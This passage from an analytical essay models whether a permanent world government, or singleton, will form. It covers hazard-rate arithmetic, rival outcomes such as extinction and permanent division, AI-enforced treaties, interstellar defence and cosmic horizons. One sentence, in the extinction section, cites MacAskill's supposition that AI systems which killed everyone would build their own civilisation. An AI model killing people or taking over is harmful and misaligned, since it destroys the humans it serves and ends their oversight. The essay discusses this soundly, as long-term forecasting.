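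His reason depends on distance, so it is much weaker in a world with instant communication, at least until people settle other star systems. His worry about despotism is weakened less, but a despotism without competitors could last a long time, as Caplan argued.

A world government could also last far longer than any empire and still rule for only a small part of the future. The million years in Assadi's example would be 0.1% of the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable.

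His point assumes that no other world government follows. If a divided world has a 1% chance of reunifying per century, a new world government forms after 10,000 years on average. A succession of million-year governments would then cover 99% of the billion years, with nearly a thousand gaps between them. Assadi worries that competition can change what powerful actors value, so that even someone who later stops the competition would choose a future that reflects it. On this view, the short divided periods could shape much of what happens under the governments that follow.

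### What a singleton now would change

If singletons come and go, founding one today may make little difference to whether one exists in the distant future. The philosopher Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, built a model of this kind of fading influence. He supposes that somebody makes a certain state of the world more likely at some starting date, and then considers two kinds of later event that would cancel the effect. A negative event takes the world out of that state. A positive event brings the state about even if it was absent at the start. Once either has happened, the starting position no longer matters. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the probability that it still matters after a time t is

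e^(−rt)

Tarsney's example is the survival of intelligent civilisation, for which a negative event would be a fatal catastrophe and a positive event might be the evolution of another intelligent species. For unification, break-ups are the negative events and later unifications are the positive ones, so r is roughly p + q. In the two-state model, the difference made by starting with a singleton is multiplied by 1 − p − q each century.

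With p at 1% and q at 4%, founding a singleton today raises the probability that one exists in 100 centuries by only 0.6 percentage points. With q at 0.01%, the gain is 36 points after 100 centuries but only 0.004 points after 1,000, even though each singleton lasts 10,000 centuries on average. The gain shrinks because the world would almost certainly have formed a singleton by then anyway. Over an endless future, founding one today adds only about 99 centuries of unified rule, close to the average wait for the next one.

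Which singleton forms matters for much longer than whether one forms now. A singleton founded today would have a 90% chance of still existing after 1,000 centuries, so its founders could still be shaping the world then. But if the world will soon lose its chance to unify, as it might once AI has settled the balance of power, no later unification would make up for a missed one, and the effect of unifying now would last as long as the singleton.

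Tarsney notes that if an event has not occurred for a long time, its unknown rate is probably low, and the same reasoning applies to the unknown hazard of unification. Similarly, if half of all singletons have a 4% chance of breaking up per century and half have a 0.01% chance, about 98% of those still standing after 100 centuries belong to the second group. In a succession of singletons, the durable ones would therefore account for most of the time, as in Levine and Modica's model.

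### Trying again

This variety among singletons gives defenders of the original argument a strong reply. They can concede that most singletons break up and claim only that each new one has some chance, say 5%, of being permanent. On average, it would then take 20 attempts to get a permanent one. If each attempt follows 10,000 years of division and each failed singleton lasts 2,500 years, that is about 250,000 years. The chance of success reaches 95% after 59 attempts, or about 735,000 years, which is a small part of the Earth's habitable future.

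If a singleton can break up, the accumulation argument applies again, with each singleton as a trial and only a permanent one as a success. Premise 2 can then be much weaker. It does not have to hold for every singleton, as long as each new one has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of being permanent.

But that floor needs a defence, as the floor in premise 1 did. If the first singleton has a 5% chance of being permanent and each failure halves the chance for the next, the probability that a permanent one ever forms is only about 10%. Failures could lower the chance if people who had escaped one world state built institutions to prevent another. They could also raise it, because the founders of the next singleton could study why the last one fell.

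The chance of getting a permanent singleton grows with repeated attempts only if the 5% means that one singleton in twenty would be permanent. If it means there is a 5% chance that permanence is possible at all, no number of attempts can raise the total above 5%.

Suppose we start with 50% credence that each singleton has a 5% chance of being permanent and 50% that none can be. After 20 singletons have failed, our credence in the first view should fall to about 26%, and after 59, to less than 5%. The attempts may also be more alike than the reply assumes. At technological maturity, founders would have the same tools every time, so if the best design lasts a million years, rebuilding it would give them another million.

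Critics can also reply that no institution is perfect, so every singleton has at least a tiny, fixed chance of breaking up in each century. If so, no singleton is permanent and the 5% is really zero. Both sides are then relying on a possibility that nobody can rule out, and they cannot both be right about the actual chances.

The disagreement matters less if the future is finite. A singleton with a one in a billion chance of breaking up per century has about a 99% chance of lasting a billion years. Defenders can therefore accept that no singleton is permanent and claim only that 5% of singletons would be this durable. This claim is weaker, but still far stronger than the history of states could support.

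The same reasoning can also support a permanently divided world. If each singleton has a 5% chance of being permanent, a critic can suppose that each divided period also has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent balance of power before anyone unifies the world. A world that starts divided then ends up as a permanent singleton slightly less than half the time.

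## Other lasting outcomes that could come first

Premise 4 requires that no other permanent outcome comes before a singleton. If the premise is false, it may be certain that the world will reach some permanent state, yet unlikely that this state will be a singleton.

### The rule for competing outcomes

Suppose that in each century an unsettled, divided world has a chance s of forming a permanent singleton, a chance d of becoming permanently divided and a chance e of going extinct. If these rates are constant, the world is still unsettled at the start of century n with probability (1 − s − d − e)^(n − 1). Multiplying this by s gives the chance that a singleton forms in that century, and adding up the results for all centuries gives the chance that a singleton comes first:

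s / (s + d + e)

Whichever century the world settles in, the three outcomes have chances in the ratio s to d to e.

Suppose that each century brings a 1% chance of a singleton (s), a 2% chance of permanent division (d) and a 1% chance of extinction (e). The world then has a 4% chance per century of settling into one of these permanent outcomes. This takes 25 centuries on average, and there is a 95% chance that it happens within 74. One of the three outcomes is certain to happen eventually, but the chance that it will be a singleton is only 25%. Extinction also has a 25% chance, and permanent division has a 50% chance.

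In the original argument a tiny chance per century was no obstacle, because enough centuries would make up for it. With a rival outcome in the race, extra time doesn't help, and only the ratio of the rates matters:

| Singleton | Permanent division | Extinction | Average wait for any outcome | Singleton comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 25 centuries | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 250 centuries | 25% |
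| 1% | none | 1% | 50 centuries | 50% |
| 1% | none | 0.01% | 99 centuries | 99% |
| 0.01% | none | 0.01% | 5,000 centuries | 50% |

For a singleton to have a 95% chance of coming first, its rate has to be 19 times the combined rate of its rivals.

A defender of the argument can suppose that the rates change over time. If the chance of extinction each century starts at 1% and halves every century, while the chance of a singleton stays at 1% and permanent division is impossible, a singleton comes first about 98% of the time. So premise 4 can hold even if rival outcomes are possible, as long as their total hazard over all time is small. But the defender has to explain why the dangers to a divided world would fade while the chance of unification did not.

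### Extinction

The 0.01% in the table is Ord's estimate of the natural existential risk per century. Humanity could perhaps remove every danger of its own making, but asteroids and volcanoes would remain until it learned to deal with them too. These natural risks barely lower the probability of a singleton if the chance of unification is 1% per century, but they cut it to one half if that chance is 0.01%.

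Human extinction might not end the process. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill says that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. Bostrom's hypothesis is about intelligent life from Earth, so a singleton founded by another species would also confirm it. If half of all extinctions led to a new divided world, the singleton's chance in the main example would rise from 25% to about 29%.

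MacAskill also gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. A singleton they formed would not count, because it would not come from Earth. He thinks AI systems that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Any singleton those systems formed would count, since they come from Earth. For this argument, their takeover would change who the participants are, and the systems might be one power or many.

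### Treaties that machines enforce

Two powers could stay separate indefinitely by binding themselves to do so. In MacAskill's version, they train an AI system to understand their treaty and make enforcing the treaty its goal. Every military and police AI on both sides has to obey the treaty and refer unclear cases to the enforcing system. The methods that would keep a singleton's AI systems loyal would also keep these systems loyal to the treaty.

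Each side also has to know that the other has kept its part of the bargain, which requires inspectors who can work out an AI's goals from its weights. MacAskill thinks advances in the study of neural networks could make this possible in principle, but nobody can do it reliably yet.

If it worked, it would remove the commitment problem that makes states afraid to bargain. If a stronger neighbour's whole army consists of machines built not to cross the agreed line, no future government there can use that army to make new demands. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest in their Forethought report that groups with different values could design AI systems around a compromise and then give those systems the military means to enforce it.

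Whether such a world would still be divided depends on how the treaty is enforced. If the signatories jointly built an enforcer stronger than any of them, it would be a single agency at the top. Bostrom explicitly allows for a singleton that its inhabitants hardly notice because it only enforces a few background conditions, such as security. But if each country kept its own forces and the treaty only stopped them from attacking, no common agency would control taxes or territory, and the world would permanently have two powers.

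This choice of words alone can change the singleton's chance considerably. Suppose that half of the 2% rate for permanent division comes from treaties with a joint enforcer. Counting those treaties as singletons would raise the singleton's chance from 25% to 50%.

A treaty also binds only those who sign it. A country outside the agreement could arm itself and attack, as could a group that had built an army in secret. A division can therefore last only if every capable power signs or the signatories are strong enough to hold off all the others.

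Defence dominance could keep the world divided without any treaty. MacAskill adds that defenders' advantage has to last until technological maturity and still hold then. A single period in which attackers were ahead might be enough for one power to conquer the rest. If no such period occurred, whoever held territory and resources at the start could keep them indefinitely.

### One objection described in two ways

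A permanent balance of power violates both premise 1 and premise 4. A critic who says the chance of unification will fall towards zero is therefore describing the same outcome as one who says permanent division may come first.

To see this, imagine a very large number of worlds like ours, leaving extinction aside. In each century, an unsettled world has a 1% chance of unifying and a 2% chance of becoming permanently divided. Suppose also that nobody can tell the permanently divided worlds from the unsettled ones, perhaps because division becomes permanent through gradual improvements in defensive weapons.

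In the first century, 1% of the divided worlds unify. After 50 centuries, about 70% of the worlds still divided are permanently so, and only 0.3% of all the divided worlds unify in the next century. That share falls to 0.07% after 100 centuries and about 0.003% after 200. In the long run, a third of all the worlds unify and the others never do. If we don't distinguish permanently divided worlds from those that could still unify, the hazard rate of unification starts at 1% per century and falls so fast that its sum over all centuries is finite.

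A hazard rate that falls fast enough also amounts to lock-in. If it starts at 1% per century and halves every century, the total remaining chance of unification after ten centuries is about 1 in 50,000. By then the world is in practice locked into division, even if no treaty or invention marks when that happened. This is an example of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's point that society has already stabilised somewhat if stable states that were once likely become permanently very unlikely.

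The world is in an absorbing state only if the hazard falls permanently. A long peace that lowers the hazard only until somebody invents a new weapon doesn't qualify.

Someone who has already lowered their estimate of the hazard rate because the world might become permanently divided should therefore not subtract a separate probability for permanent division, since that would count the objection twice. An estimate of 1% per century "as long as the world remains unsettled" can go into the formula above, but an estimate that averages over all the ways a divided world might develop already includes the chance of permanent division.

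### Dispersal into space

Space settlement could make division permanent without anybody intending it. Finnveden et al. give the example of independent waves of colonists. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, more than 300 times as long as the average empire in Ciliberti's data lasted.

Dispersal might begin surprisingly soon. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AI and tiny robots that would use local materials to build an industry, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

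If the instructions all came from one government, the settlements might remain parts of one order. But if several rivals launched their own craft, or the settlers stopped following instructions, independent powers would exist in many places, and a government of the Earth alone would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

Whether the colonies could stay independent depends on how well they can defend themselves. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to capture. If so, the original division of systems among owners could last indefinitely, whether it was decided by first arrival, auction or some agreed procedure. Owners might sell or give away a few systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the original one.

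### Attack and defence between the stars

Over short distances in space, attackers may well have the advantage. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) imagines a cold war between spacefaring powers in which a surprise attack can come from many directions. The worst threat is an asteroid large enough to shatter a planet, and nobody can build fortifications against it. The victims might not know who had attacked them, so deterrence would be weaker than between nuclear powers on Earth.

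*Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Daniel Deudney, who warns that giant lasers might be able to strike across the inner solar system in about the time ballistic missiles take to cross the Earth. But he expects the distances in the outer solar system and beyond to be too great for such fast strikes.

For much larger distances, the most detailed discussion is an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which Rob Wiblin presented for 80,000 Hours in 2026. Millidge considers a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent.

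The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser beam powered by stars all over its galaxy. By Wiblin's figures, the beam could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and it would arrive without warning. But Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so an attacker there sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict where a star will be by then, but not where a habitat that moves about at random will be. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, then in five million years it will be about a thousand times the distance between the Earth and the Sun from its predicted position.

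A projectile with its own sensors could find such a habitat, since it can correct its course as it gets closer. But even at 90% of light speed, it would give a defender who saw the launch more than 250,000 years of warning. A small push from a laser would be enough to make it miss, and the push takes far less energy than the launch did. Invasion ships would do even worse, because they have to brake before they arrive, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years.

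Wiblin concludes that the universe will probably end up as a "stable patchwork" in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. The defender's advantage grows with distance, and conquest would use up more resources than it could gain. An attacker who hated the other civilisation might go to war anyway, but would be very unlikely to destroy it completely.

This supports the idea of permanent division, with some reservations. The analysis assumes a defender who has prepared for war by spreading out and moving off predictable orbits. On this account, a cloud of moving habitats is easy to hold, but stars and the solar collectors around them are easy targets. That doesn't fit well with MacAskill's suggestion that star systems are easy to hold.

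The advantage also shrinks over shorter distances. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, so the information gunners there used to aim would be about 8.5 years old when their beam arrived. In that time, the same change of speed moves a habitat only about 270,000 kilometres, less than the distance to the Moon. Conquest may therefore remain possible within a galaxy long after it has become hopeless between galaxies.

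On the other hand, to unite its rivals, an attacker has to govern them or at least make them obey its threats, not just destroy them. A ruler in Andromeda who threatened the Milky Way would wait five million years for a reply.

### Disasters on the scale of a galaxy

Dispersal also changes the chance of extinction, because a civilisation spread across many stars could survive the loss of any one settlement. But Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some disasters, such as vacuum decay and self-replicating machines, could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. Any independent settlement might cause one, so the risk grows with the number of settlements as well as with time. If a million settlements each had a one in a billion chance per century of starting such a disaster, the combined rate would be about 0.1% per century, and the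 average wait about 100,000 years.

Stone thinks that only an extremely widespread and effective system of governance could prevent a dispersed civilisation from eventually destroying itself. Such a system would look a lot like a singleton.

A commenter on Stone's post replies that most of these disasters either can be defended against, as with self-replicating machines, or depend on shaky assumptions about physics. This criticism is fair, but with enough independent settlements, a single real danger that has no defence would still justify the worry.

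### Cosmic horizons

The expansion of the universe will eventually make division irreversible. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that gravity holds the galaxies within a group together, but the space between groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. In about 150 billion years, not even light will be able to cross from one group to the next. The Milky Way, Andromeda and the smaller galaxies around them will then be permanently cut off from other groups. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

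Some of the separation has already happened. A signal sent from Earth today can eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that region contains about 20 billion galaxies. But a traveller who wants to send news home can go only half that far, and a sphere of half the radius has one eighth of the volume. Even an empire that expanded at the speed of light would therefore never hear back from about seven eighths of the space it settled.

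These limits depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the energy that drives the acceleration keeps a constant density. Ord notes that this is not settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, no horizon would cut the regions off, and a civilisation could keep spreading until it met others.

If the standard cosmological model is right, the horizon will eventually make unification between distant groups of galaxies impossible. The common objection to permanent division, that no hazard ever falls to exactly zero, therefore doesn't apply here. A balance of power between the groups doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to last the 1.5 billion centuries until then. If the chance of unification is one in 100 billion per century, the total chance over that period is only about 1.5%.

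### What defenders can still claim

A singleton could form before anyone leaves the solar system and then decide who may leave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant institution could stop others from settling space outside its control. Civilisation as a whole would lose very little by waiting for such an institution. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years puts about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of ten million years about 0.2%.

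If the first to arrive keeps what it finds, however, a single faction that waits while its rivals launch may lose nearly everything. Rival factions therefore have a strong reason to leave early unless they have already united or agreed to hold back.

This reply also implies that unification has a deadline. Suppose independent settlement becomes irreversible in five centuries. A 1% chance of unification per century then gives a singleton only about a 5% chance of forming in time. For a 95% chance, the rate would have to be about 45% per century. Someone who expects AI to unify the world quickly might accept that rate, but the argument would no longer rely on a small chance adding up over a very long time.

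Defenders can also say that no balance of power is permanent. If the lasting division in the main example always breaks down eventually and returns the world to its earlier, unsettled condition, it only causes a delay. Extinction is then the only other lasting outcome, and it has the same 1% chance as a singleton, so the chance of an eventual singleton rises from 25% to 50%. If extinction were impossible as well, a singleton would be certain, as in the original argument.

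But people can also die out during a long balance of power. If the balance is as likely to end in extinction as in renewed rivalry, the chance of a singleton is only one third. And if every balance must fail because no arrangement is perfect, then every singleton must fail too, and premise 2 is false. The reply also fails once regions have drifted beyond each other's horizon.

A third possibility is that each isolated region ends up under its own singleton. Bostrom says that many singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to affect one another. Defenders who predict this outcome give up the claim that one agency will rule everything that comes from Earth.

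That claim may be trivial or very demanding, depending on whether it is about some regions or all of them. If there are 1,000 isolated regions and each has an independent 1% chance of ending up with a singleton, the chance that at least one will is more than 99.99%. But if each has a 99% chance, the chance that all of them will is only about 0.004%.

Regional singletons would also lack much of the point of Bostrom's concept, because regions that can never affect each other have no coordination problems to solve between them. But a power that ruled only the Milky Way while an independent Andromeda could still send ships there would not be a singleton under his definition, even if it had nothing to fear from them.
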